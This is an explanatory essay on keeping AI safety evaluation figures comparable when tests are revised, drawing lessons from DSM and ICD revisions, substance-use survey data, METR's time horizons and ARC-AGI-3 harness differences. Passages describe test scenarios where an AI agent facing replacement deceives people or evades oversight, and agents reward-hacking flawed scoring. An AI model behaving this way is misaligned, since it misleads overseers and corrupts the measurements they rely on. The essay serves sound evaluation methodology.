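# Keeping AI safety evaluations comparable when the standard changes: lessons from revisions of psychiatric diagnostic manuals

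## How diagnostic manuals and AI evaluations are revised

A diagnostic manual gives clinicians and statisticians rules for deciding whether a person has a particular disorder. An AI safety evaluation similarly sets tasks, a grading method and a pass mark for an AI model, and produces a figure such as the share of hacking tasks the model solved. Institutions revise both kinds of standard. After a revision, the published figures may change because patients or models have changed, or only because the rules have, and readers cannot tell which from the figures alone. Health statisticians have faced this problem since about 1900, and psychiatrists face it again with each new edition of their manual.

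The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency, surveys people aged 12 or older every year about alcohol, drugs and mental health. The survey estimated that about 20 million had a substance use disorder in 2019. The 2020 estimate was 40.3 million, or 14.5% of that population, according to SAMHSA's *Highlights for the 2020 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2021). Addiction is unlikely to have really doubled in a year, even during a pandemic. In 2020 the survey also switched to the criteria of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 (2013) from those of its predecessor, DSM-IV (1994). Interviewing changed that year too, and SAMHSA warns readers in its *2020 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* not to compare 2020 with any other year. The agency says, correctly, that each edition gives the right answer by its own criteria, but the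 two published totals don't show whether addiction rose or how much of the extra 20 million came from the new criteria.

### The two manuals

The American Psychiatric Association produces the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). For each disorder, the manual lists symptoms and states how many a person must have, and usually for how long. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) lists the manual's users as psychiatrists, psychologists, other physicians, researchers and insurance companies. A single change in wording can therefore affect treatment, research and payment at the same time.

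*Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026) dates the manual's present form to DSM-III, published in 1980. A revised version, DSM-III-R, followed in 1987, then DSM-IV in 1994, DSM-IV-TR in 2000, DSM-5 in 2013 and DSM-5-TR in 2022. "TR" stands for text revision. In these versions the editors mainly rewrote the explanatory text and left most criteria alone, though DSM-5-TR also added a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder.

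The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all diseases and causes of death and includes a chapter on mental disorders. Governments use it to count deaths and hospital diagnoses, and often to calculate hospital payments. WHO's member states vote to adopt each revision at the World Health Assembly, and each country then switches when it is ready. The metadata organisation Dublin Core lists the international dates below. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) gives the American dates up to ICD-10.

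| Revision | Adopted | In effect internationally | First used for US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-8 | 1966 | 1968 | 1968 |
| ICD-9 | 1976 | 1979 | 1979 |
| ICD-10 | 1990 | 1993 | 1999 |
| ICD-11 | 2019 | 2022 | not yet in use |

### Why the manuals change, and what that does to statistics

A disease classification becomes useless to doctors if it isn't updated as medical knowledge advances. Anderson and colleagues write that the ICD is revised to keep up with advances in the naming of diseases and in knowledge of their causes, and to keep figures comparable between countries. They also write that a new revision costs governments a good deal and often badly disrupts the time series of deaths and illness. If all countries adopt the new revision, their figures remain comparable with one another, but each country has a break in its own time series.

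Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee planning the next DSM, named advances in science, clinical practice and "sociocultural understanding" as reasons for revision at a press conference covered by WBHM. An older account, *Alternative futures for the DSM revision process*, describes a model of slow iteration, in which each edition should bring rough constructs closer to the diseases as they exist in nature. DSM-III presented itself as "only one still frame" in a continuing process. DSM-IV was more cautious and required sufficient evidence for any change. Iteration is a good reason to alter a category, but it doesn't help a statistician compare new figures with twenty years of figures counted under the old one.

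Pneumonia shows the mechanism at its plainest. It is often the last stage of some other illness, and the ICD has a rule for such cases: where the condition first selected as the cause of death is obviously a consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder should choose that other condition. ICD-10 widened the range of conditions that can count as having led to pneumonia. A certificate that went under pneumonia in 1998 might therefore have gone under stroke or diabetes in 1999. Recorded pneumonia deaths drop, other causes rise a little, and nobody has died of anything different. (American statisticians measured the size of such shifts by coding one set of certificates under both revisions.)

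Some users of diagnostic manuals keep the old definitions after a revision. *Global, regional, and national burden of mental disorders* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates illness in 204 countries and territories, mostly used ICD-10 or DSM-IV-TR definitions in its 2021 round so that measurements would stay comparable. This preserves the trend, but the estimates drift away from what clinicians now diagnose, and researchers eventually stop collecting evidence under the old definitions.

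### The next DSM

On 28 January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published a roadmap for the next edition of the DSM, consisting of one strategy paper and four commentaries. The association's summary, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), describes a proposed assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances, functioning and quality of life; biomarkers and other biological factors; diagnoses, at several levels of specificity and severity; and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The committee would also like to replace "Statistical" in the title with "Scientific". Nitin Gogtay, one of its vice chairs, explains in the association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders* that the manual no longer has much statistics in it, whereas the first edition was probably meant in part to document how common each condition was. It is unclear whether the new name is settled.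 The January release only suggests it, but in May *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026), in the association's newspaper Psychiatric News, reported that the manual "will be renamed". There is no firm timetable.

The plan to make the DSM a "living document" matters more than its title to anyone who counts cases. Gogtay complains that gaps of ten or twelve years between versions have made the manual static while the science advanced. The committee hopes to publish changes online, as close to real time as it can without "undue disruption", but has not yet decided how often. A separate committee continues to review proposals to amend DSM-5-TR.

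Frequent updates would replace one large, well-publicized break in comparability every decade or so with a series of small ones, which are easier to miss. Today, readers who see "DSM-5 criteria" in a survey report know more or less which rule the survey applied. If the manual were updated continually, the report would also have to give the date of the criteria it used.

### Where countries stand with ICD-11

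ICD-11 took effect on 1 January 2022, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries "at various stages of implementation". The phrase covers a great deal. WHO's total was already 132 in May 2024, and the breakdown that Dublin Core reproduces from that month has 72 countries that had begun work, translation included, and 50 that were running or extending pilots. Only 14 were collecting or reporting data in the new codes. (The three groups add up to 136, so a few countries must appear twice.)

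Malaysia, among the countries furthest along, has been moving its national health data system to ICD-11 since 2023 and now uses it for national reporting, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's newsletter *Health Classifications Update 9* (2026). Sweden expects to switch for deaths in 2027 and for hospital admissions in 2028, Japan for deaths by 2027, and the Netherlands by about 2031. Britain has ruled out moving the whole National Health Service on one day. *ICD-11 and diabetes* reports that Brazil is aiming for 2027 and that South Korea plans a pilot in 2028 and full adoption by 2031. Australia is also aiming for 2031, but its agencies were still preparing the business case in August 2026, according to Pulse+IT's *Update on ICD-11 at next HIMAA conference* (2026).

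In Germany, the federal institute responsible told the country's main medical journal that it could not foresee when ICD-11 would replace the German version of ICD-10 for official purposes, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026) reported on 2 December. The institute first wants to evaluate the effects on what doctors and hospitals earn, on quality assurance, on the transfers that even out risk between health insurers, and on health reporting. These are typical of what comes to depend on a classification after a few decades of use. In the United States, a federal advisory committee, NCVHS (2024), was still asking the health department to put one office in charge of coordinating ICD-11 for the coding of illness.

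WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* confirms that countries face no penalty for adopting ICD-11 late, though WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018. Countries will therefore switch in different years, and for a decade or so, data from two countries in the same year may be coded under different revisions. Meanwhile, WHO continues to release new versions of ICD-11, and AIHW reports that its committee accepted 154 of the 180 change proposals it reviewed in 2025.

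### AI safety evidence and who revises it

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test a model before release and describe the results in a system card, a document published with the model. System cards consist mostly of four kinds of evidence.

Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. The result is usually the share of tasks the model solves. Misbehaviour tests measure what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. The tester builds a scenario, such as an office where an AI agent can read the company's email and learns that it will soon be replaced, and counts the runs in which the agent deceives someone or evades oversight. Refusal tests measure the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Testers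 often add harmless requests that sound alarming, to catch a model that refuses too much. Audits are less structured than these tests. People, or AI models working on their instructions, probe the model through many conversations and report their findings, sometimes as scores and sometimes as a few paragraphs of description.

Some of these kinds of evidence depend more on judgement than others. In many hacking tests the model must retrieve a hidden string of characters, and a short program can check whether it did. There is no such check for deception, so someone has to write down which signs count and how clear they must be, and a person or an AI model has to read the transcript and decide. That written rule is a case definition, like the DSM's criteria for depression, and the lessons from psychiatry apply most to rules of this kind.

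Many organizations revise AI evaluations, and none holds the position that the American Psychiatric Association and WHO hold in medicine. Developers rewrite their own tests between system cards. Academic groups and companies issue new versions of public benchmarks, and outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR maintain their own suites. Their reasons for revising overlap only partly with those in psychiatry. Often the best models solve nearly every task, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. In other cases, someone finds broken tasks or a wrong answer key, or the questions have leaked into the training data for new models. Sometimes the AI model that did the grading is retired and has to be replaced.

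Such a revision can change much more than the questions. The evaluation standard includes everything that determines the result: the tasks, criteria, grader, settings, pass mark and scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. DSM-IV's criteria lasted nineteen years, whereas three or four generations of models is a long time for an AI test to stay unchanged and useful.

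### From case to decision

Medicine and AI evaluation produce and use their figures in the same steps. Each case leaves a record, someone applies a rule to that record, the results are counted, and someone acts on the count.

| Step | Death statistics | Substance use survey | AI misbehaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A death | A person in the sample | One run of a model through a scenario |
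| Recorded evidence | The death certificate | Answers to the questionnaire | The transcript of the run |
| Rule | ICD rules for the underlying cause | DSM criteria | The grader's written criteria |
| Count | Deaths from each cause | People with a disorder | Share of runs showing the misbehaviour |
| Decision | Public health priorities | Planning and funding of treatment | Whether to release the model, and with what safeguards |

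Death statistics have the most explicit version of the chain. As Anderson and colleagues describe the death certificate, the physician writes the condition that led directly to death on the top line and works downwards, with each line giving the cause of the one above. A second part of the form lists conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of that sequence. The coder normally accepts the lowest line used as the underlying cause, meaning the disease or injury that started the sequence. But some physicians write the sequence upside down, and some write only "cardiac arrest", which doesn't identify the underlying cause. WHO has standard rules for choosing a more informative cause in these cases. The figure for deaths from diabetes therefore depends on how many people died of it, how doctors fill in the forms, and coding rules that WHO revises.

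A change at one step affects all later steps but no earlier ones. If only the rule changes, researchers can apply the new rule to the old certificates or transcripts. If the evidence changes, for example because interviews have moved from in person to online or an AI agent has received better tools, the earlier years may have no suitable evidence to which researchers can apply the new rule. A revised pass mark affects only the decision, so a reader can undo the change if the underlying score was published.

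### Three differences between patients and models

**Evaluators can retest old models.** A developer can run last year's model on this year's test in an afternoon, and repeat the run as often as it likes. AI evaluators can therefore often measure directly what health statisticians have to reconstruct, since no one can go back to 2019 and interview Americans about their drinking that year. Outsiders who can use a model only through the company's service lose this option when the company retires the model. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public can be run for as long as somebody keeps a copy and suitable software.

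**Developers can train on a test.** Revising the criteria for depression does not change patients' symptoms, though hospitals paid by diagnosis have a reason to prefer the codes that pay better. An AI developer, however, can change the model being measured by training it on tasks much like those in the test, either deliberately or because the questions were in text gathered from the internet. If a model scores 90% on the old version and 70% on the new one, the new version may be harder, or training may have inflated the old score. Questions kept in both versions to link them have the same problem, because they have been in circulation longest.

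**Evaluators have few models to compare.** An evaluator measuring how a revision changed scores may have only ten models, while a national statistics office has millions of death certificates. Several of those models may be successive releases from one company that share much of their training.

Suppose a new version of a test lowers scores by an amount that varies between models, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. If nine unrelated models take both versions, the standard error of the average drop is 6/√9, or two points, so a measured drop of five points is compatible with a true average drop of roughly one to nine. With 90,000 cases instead of nine models, the standard error would be 0.02 points. Adding tasks to the test does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it measures the drop for each of the nine models more precisely, but a tenth model may still behave unlike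 any of them.

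## Listing what a revision changes

SAMHSA, the agency that runs the American drug survey, worked out how DSM-5 would affect the survey's figures four years before the survey switched to it. Its *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016) lists half a dozen changes for substance use alone. DSM-5 dropped one symptom, repeated legal trouble, and added another, craving. It merged abuse and dependence into a single disorder that requires two of eleven symptoms, where DSM-IV had required one of four for abuse and three of seven for dependence. It also removed a rule about people who qualified for both diagnoses, put cocaine and amphetamines in the same category, and added a withdrawal syndrome for cannabis.

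Some of these changes add cases and others remove them, and the balance varies from place to place. SAMHSA cites studies that applied both sets of criteria to the same people. Switching to DSM-5 raised the measured rate of alcohol use disorder from 9.7% to 10.8% among American adults and from 6.0% to 9.7% among Australians who had drunk in the past year, but lowered it from 5.4% to 4.4% among current drinkers in the Netherlands. So no single factor could convert old rates into DSM-5 rates. Anyone revising an AI evaluation faces the same difficulty and should first separate the revision into its individual changes, because different changes need different remedies.

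| Kind of change | What differs | What a comparison of old and new figures needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which signs count | Stored records that show the new signs |
| Threshold | How many signs, or how severe | Stored records or scores, to recount |
| Categories | Which cases share a figure | A crosswalk, or figures for the smaller categories |
| Choice rule | Where a case goes if it fits several categories | The same cases coded under both rules |
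| Instrument or setting | How testers obtain the evidence | The same people or models, assessed both ways |
| Items | Which questions or tasks the test contains | Results for each item, or new runs |
| Statistical model | How results become a published figure | Stored results, to recalculate |

### Criteria, categories and the choice between them

Dropping the legal symptom made almost no difference for alcohol. In the survey's data for 2002 to 2012, 0.8% of respondents reported legal trouble from drinking, and only 0.1% reported it without any other symptom. SAMHSA could recalculate the old years by ignoring the answers about legal trouble. Adding craving was harder because the questionnaire had never included it. SAMHSA considered estimating the missing answers from other surveys, but those were ten to twenty years old and left out adolescents.

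The criteria of an AI deception test might change in a similar way. Suppose the grader used to count only false statements as deception, and now also counts leaving a failed check out of a report. The grader can reread old transcripts for such omissions if they show that the check failed.

Merging categories looks harmless, since no individual case changes, but the merged figure is usually smaller than the sum of the old ones. If an AI model lies to its user in 8 of 100 runs, hides something from its overseers in 5, and does both in 3, a new category of "deception" covers 10 runs. Adding the two published rates gives 13. People who misuse both cocaine and amphetamines cause the same discrepancy in the drug survey. SAMHSA's suggestion was to publish the combined stimulant figure alongside the figures for each drug, which preserves both series. (DSM-5 merged the autism diagnoses too, with consequences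 for people who already had one.)

Some cases fit two categories, and whoever classifies them needs a rule for choosing one. Under DSM-IV, a person who met the criteria for both abuse and dependence received only the diagnosis of dependence, so the abuse figures left out many people with symptoms of abuse. METR faces a similar choice in its tests of how long a software task AI agents can complete. An agent sometimes passes a task's automatic check by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so the run fits the categories of both a pass and what testers call reward hacking. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. If METR accepted the automatic result, some agents' scores would rise even though their performance had not improved.

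### The clinical significance criterion

DSM-IV raised the threshold for many disorders at once because of concern that the symptom lists also fit people with mild, normal troubles. *DSM-IV Diagnostic Criterion for Clinical Significance* (Spitzer and Wakefield, 1999) explains that in almost half of the manual's criteria sets, the symptoms now had to cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" in social life, work or some other important area. The symptoms on the lists stayed the same.

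Researchers could estimate the effect using two large surveys, the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study (ECA) from the early 1980s and the National Comorbidity Survey (NCS) from the early 1990s. The surveys had put the share of American adults with a mental or substance use disorder in a given year at 28% and 30%, which many epidemiologists found implausibly high. Both surveys predate DSM-IV, but their interviewers had asked whether symptoms interfered with people's lives, and whether people had told a professional about them or taken medication.

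In *Revised prevalence estimates of mental disorders in the United States*, Narrow and colleagues (2002) used those answers as a stand-in for clinical significance. They reanalyzed data on 20,861 people in the ECA and 8,098 in the NCS, counting people who met the symptom criteria for a disorder only if they had sought treatment or reported "a lot" of interference. Among 18- to 54-year-olds, the share with any disorder in the past year fell by 17% in the ECA and by 32% in the NCS. These are relative falls, so a 32% fall from a rate of 30% leaves about 20%. For a national estimate, they took the lower of the two surveys' figures for each disorder and arrived at 18.5% of adults. Always choosing the lower figure reduces the total under any threshold, so part of the drop to 18.5% is unrelated to clinical significance.

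The new threshold brought the two surveys' rates closer together across all disorders, but moved them further apart for alcohol use disorders. Wakefield and Schmitz (2014), in *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, report that the ECA rate fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the NCS rate fell from 9.9% to 6.5%. They also object to using treatment as a sign of disorder, since that undermines the point of a survey outside the clinic. Other critics accused Narrow's team of attempting "to declare that mild cases do not exist". A statistician can record how many cases the threshold removed without settling that argument about what a disorder is.

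The criterion had a much smaller effect on depression when clinicians applied it directly. In *On the Threshold of Disorder* (Zimmerman, Chelminski and Young, 2004), trained interviewers assessed 1,500 psychiatric outpatients in Rhode Island. All 979 who had ever had the symptoms of major depression met the criterion, whereas it had removed 36% of such cases in the NCS reanalysis. But for specific phobias, the criterion excluded 206 of 390 patients.

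People who seek treatment are usually distressed already, which may explain some of the difference. Zimmerman and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole difference, because many of their patients were too mildly depressed to qualify for an antidepressant trial. They suspect that the reanalysis was stricter than DSM-IV itself. If they are right, part of the 32% fall in the NCS came from using a stand-in for the manual's own wording.

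How severe an impairment must be for a diagnosis matters as much as whether impairment is required at all. *Prevalence of DSM-IV disorders in a population-based sample* covers 1,154 Dutch children aged 5 to 8, whose parents completed detailed diagnostic interviews. The share of children with a disorder was 31.1% when no impairment was required, 22.9% when mild impairment was required and 10.3% when severe impairment was required.

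AI results can be just as sensitive to a threshold. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a chosen rate. From the same runs, METR estimates that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and a little over one hour at 80%. If a company reported the 50% horizon in one system card and the 80% horizon in the next, its model could appear to have become far less capable.

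### Setting: the two versions of ARC-AGI-3

The ECA and the NCS produced different rates even before Narrow's team changed the threshold. *What is Normal?* reports rates of 4.2% in the ECA and 10.1% in the NCS for major depression, and 1.6% and 7.4% for social phobia. It attributes such gaps to differences in how researchers constructed the interviews. The surveys also used different editions of the DSM, but that can't fully explain the gaps. Wakefield and Schmitz describe an earlier attempt to apply similar criteria to both surveys and give both samples the same mix of ages and sexes. The rate of alcohol dependence was still 4.6% in one and 8.3% in the other.

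The AI counterpart of an interview is the scaffold, or harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games, a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it in two setups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own memory tools, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

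ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It reports the model's scores in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
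| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Scores on the standard harness and with the adapter differ by 36 to 80 points, so no fixed adjustment converts one into the other. Progress also looks different on the two setups. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score on the standard harness rose by almost eight points, while the adapter score was already close to the maximum.

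Many people nevertheless compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had itself published the mismatched pair. On the standard harness, the score still rose a lot, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapter. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness it criticised discarded the model's reasoning and cut off earlier parts of the conversation, whereas ChatGPT keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize values the standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would want the adapter score, because a malicious user could have the same memory tools, and also the standard score,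 to compare models.

ARC Prize's rule is to report the two setups separately and label each result. But the table on its *Results* page has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% with no label for the setup.

### Items: Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

The drug survey's total depends on which drugs it covers. Respondents can name other drugs, such as "bath salts", but SAMHSA does not assess whether they have a disorder involving those drugs, so it expects the total to be slightly too low. Adding questions about those disorders would raise the total even if no criterion changed.

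Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools. A reader can't tell how much of the six-point difference comes from the model, the questions or the tools. If a refined test only deletes questions, anyone who has kept the old models' answers to each question can recalculate their scores, but if it rewords questions, evaluators have to run those models again.

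METR measured the effect of changing only the items by recalculating its results without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the fall simply reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's result.

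### Statistical model: METR's correction

Narrow's team could have averaged the two surveys instead of taking the lower figure for each disorder. The same interviews would then have produced a higher national estimate. METR's choice of model is less visible to readers, but it also affects the published figure. For each AI agent, METR fits a curve for the probability p of completing a task that takes a human t hours:

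p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software estimated h and β with a penalty on large values of β, a technique called regularization that statisticians use to avoid extreme estimates. METR had included the penalty by mistake, and it made all the curves slightly too shallow.

Solving the formula for h shows why the slope matters: ln h = ln t + (1/β) ln(p/(1−p)). Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Correcting β from 0.55 to 0.60 lowers its time horizon from 12.4 hours to 10.1, a drop of 19%. For an agent that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same correction raises the horizon from 4.8 minutes to 6.0.

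METR's real results followed this pattern. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The penalty had also tended to make the weakest models look worse than they were, so the mistake had exaggerated the growth in capabilities over time. METR could correct it from stored results, without rerunning any agents.

### A version number for comparability

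Software version numbers often have three parts, and a rise in the first means that older programs may stop working. An evaluation's publisher could use the same form to show readers which results they can compare. The first number would rise when the publisher can't recalculate the old results from stored evidence, so models must take the test again. The second would rise when results change and the publisher has recalculated all the earlier ones. The third would rise for corrections that change no results, which the publisher should confirm by re-scoring a sample.

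Readers could then compare a result from version 2.3 with one from version 2.1 only by using the recalculated value for 2.1. They should not compare either with a result from version 1.

| Revision | Number that rises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the legal symptom | Second | Statisticians can ignore a stored answer |
| Adding craving | First | Interviewers never asked about it |
| Adding clinical significance | First | The old surveys contain only a stand-in |
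| HLE-Diamond | Second if it only deletes questions, otherwise first | Reworded questions need new answers |
| METR's larger task suite | First | Agents have to attempt the new tasks |
| METR's regularization correction | Second | METR could recalculate from stored results |
| ARC-AGI-3's provider adapter | None | Both setups remain in use |

METR changed its label from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 when it enlarged the task suite, but kept the label 1.1 after the March correction, which has a dated entry in its public list of updates. A figure quoted as "Time Horizon 1.1" without a date could therefore come from before or after the correction. Under the proposed rule, the larger suite would have been version 2.0.0 and the correction 2.1.0.

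The rule is limited for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize intends to keep both setups, while a new version number suggests that the old version has been replaced. The name of the result should therefore include the setup, as in "ARC-AGI-3, standard harness". Version numbers also don't show the size of an effect. Adding the craving criterion raises the first number even if it adds few cases, but a 20% correction raises only the second.

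A single version number for a whole manual or test collection would be too coarse. For example, the addition of prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR affects a count of people with any disorder but not a count of people with depression. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source library, gives each task its own version number. The number starts at 0 and goes up by one with each breaking change, and the library's developers ask users to report it with the score. This is a good basis, but a single number can't show whether someone can recalculate the earlier results or needs to run the task again.

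### A sample change log

Published AI scores sometimes change without explanation. TNW reports that after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ExploitBench test had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI did not sell for that model. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that companies should have to say what changed when they revise a published figure.

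A change log can list what a revision changes in a few lines. The example below is for an imaginary deception test with 60 scenarios, which nine models have each attempted ten times. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Date | Kind of change | What changed | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 9 Nov 2026 | Setting | Agents can keep notes between sessions | Seven models ran again, and their rates rose by 0 to 11 points. The other two are no longer available and have no version 3 result |
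| 2.2.0 | 14 Sep 2026 | Statistical model | The average gives more weight to rarer types of scenario | Recalculation changed all nine rates, at most from 12% to 10% |
| 2.1.0 | 3 Aug 2026 | Criteria | Leaving a failed check out of a report counts as deception | Regrading all 5,400 transcripts raised rates by 1 to 6 points |
| 2.0.1 | 20 Jul 2026 | Correction | Fixed a spelling mistake in the grader's instructions | Regrading 500 transcripts changed no verdict |
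| 2.0.0 | 6 Jul 2026 | Items | Replaced 12 scenarios that had appeared online | All nine models ran again, and their rates changed by −2 to +5 points |
| 1.0.0 | 2 Mar 2026 | First release | | |

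## Scoring stored evidence by the old and the new rules

When a revision changes only the rule, the easiest way to measure its effect is dual scoring, which means applying the old and new rules to the same stored records and comparing the counts. Nobody has to repeat interviews or rerun a model, and because the records are the same, any difference between the counts comes from the rule. The method works only if the records are detailed enough. If a survey stored every answer, researchers can apply almost any rule that uses those answers, but they can't apply a new rule if it stored only the final diagnosis.

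Researchers could work out how much of the 2020 jump in alcohol use disorder in the American drug survey came from the change of manual, because the survey's answers had been kept and that year's questionnaire included the questions needed to apply both DSM-IV and DSM-5.

### Who gains and who loses a diagnosis

DSM-IV divided the symptoms into two lists. The four abuse symptoms were mostly about consequences: failing at work, school or home, using the substance in dangerous situations, legal trouble, and trouble with other people. The seven dependence symptoms included tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, and spending a lot of time on the substance. DSM-IV required one abuse symptom or three dependence symptoms for a diagnosis. DSM-5 combines the lists, replaces legal trouble with craving, and requires any two symptoms. It classes a disorder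 as mild with two or three symptoms, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more.

| Symptoms in the past year | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two dependence symptoms | No diagnosis | Mild disorder |
| One dependence symptom and craving | No diagnosis | Mild disorder |
| Drunk driving only | Abuse | No diagnosis |
| Legal trouble and one dependence symptom | Abuse | No diagnosis |
| Three dependence symptoms | Dependence | Mild disorder |
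| Drunk driving and three dependence symptoms | Dependence | Moderate disorder |

When the criteria change, some people gain a diagnosis and others lose one, but the published rate shows only the net effect. SAMHSA re-scored its survey answers from 2002 to 2012 using every DSM-5 symptom except craving, and the rate of alcohol use disorder rose from 7.4% to 8.5%. Since 2.4% of the population gained a diagnosis and the rate rose by only 1.1 points, about 1.3% must have lost one. Losses can also exceed gains, as in the Singapore survey that Subramaniam, Abdin and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Differences in the Prevalence and Profile of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Alcohol Use*.

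### Two rates from one sample

Bailey, Quinn and McHugh (2024), in *Implications of the shift to DSM-5 for alcohol use disorder prevalence estimates*, applied both sets of criteria to the 2020 answers. The share of people with an alcohol use disorder in the past year was 5.4% under DSM-IV and 10.1% under DSM-5. The comparability ratio, the new count divided by the old one for the same cases, is therefore 1.87. In a population of about 278 million people aged 12 or over, the difference is roughly 13 million.

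Under the old rule, DSM-IV, the rate had stayed between 5.3% and 5.9% from 2015 to 2019, so 5.4% in 2020 looks ordinary. Bailey and colleagues also checked the survey's questions about drinking, and found no increase in the share of people who had ever drunk, or in how often drinkers drank or binged. These comparisons over time are weaker evidence than the two rates from 2020, because the survey moved largely online that autumn. That move can't explain the gap between 5.4% and 10.1%, since both figures come from the same interviews.

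Compton, Einstein and Han (2024), in *12-month Prevalence Estimates of Substance Use Disorders*, scored the 2021 answers of adults under 65 by both the DSM-IV and DSM-5 rules for alcohol, cannabis, cocaine and prescription opioids. The DSM-5 rates were 1.6 to 2.6 times the DSM-IV rates. When they left craving out of the DSM-5 rule, the rates were still 1.3 to 2.1 times the DSM-IV rates. This change removed many mild cases but very few moderate or severe ones.

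Removing one change at a time is an easy way to find out which part of a revision matters, but the result depends on the other parts. Craving creates a new case only if a person is exactly one symptom short of the threshold, so its effect would be different under a threshold of three.

The two studies also used different questions. SAMHSA's *2021 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (2022) explains that revised questions on substance use disorders replaced those used in 2020. The DSM-IV rate for 2021 therefore comes from applying the old rule to answers to the new questions. It can be used to compare the two editions within 2021, but not to extend the series that ended in 2019.

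### Diagnostic orphans

Most of the difference that remains after removing craving comes from people whom researchers call diagnostic orphans. They had one or two dependence symptoms and no abuse symptoms, so they received no diagnosis under DSM-IV, even though someone with a single abuse symptom did. Closing this gap was one reason for merging abuse and dependence into a single disorder.

According to an editorial accompanying Compton's study, 1,559 people aged 18 to 64 in the 2021 survey had an alcohol use disorder under DSM-5 but not under DSM-IV, and all of them had exactly two DSM-IV dependence symptoms. So did all 77 people in the same position for prescription opioids and all 38 for cocaine. For cannabis, 1,148 of 1,278 had two of these symptoms. The other 130 had one, plus cannabis withdrawal, which DSM-IV did not recognise.

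The rules guarantee this unanimity if craving doesn't count. Anyone with an abuse symptom already had a DSM-IV diagnosis, as did anyone with three dependence symptoms. The only possible new alcohol cases are therefore people with exactly two dependence symptoms. The editorial's figures seem to exclude craving, because otherwise someone with one dependence symptom and craving would appear among the new cases. Since the pattern is guaranteed, the editorial's useful finding is the number of orphans.

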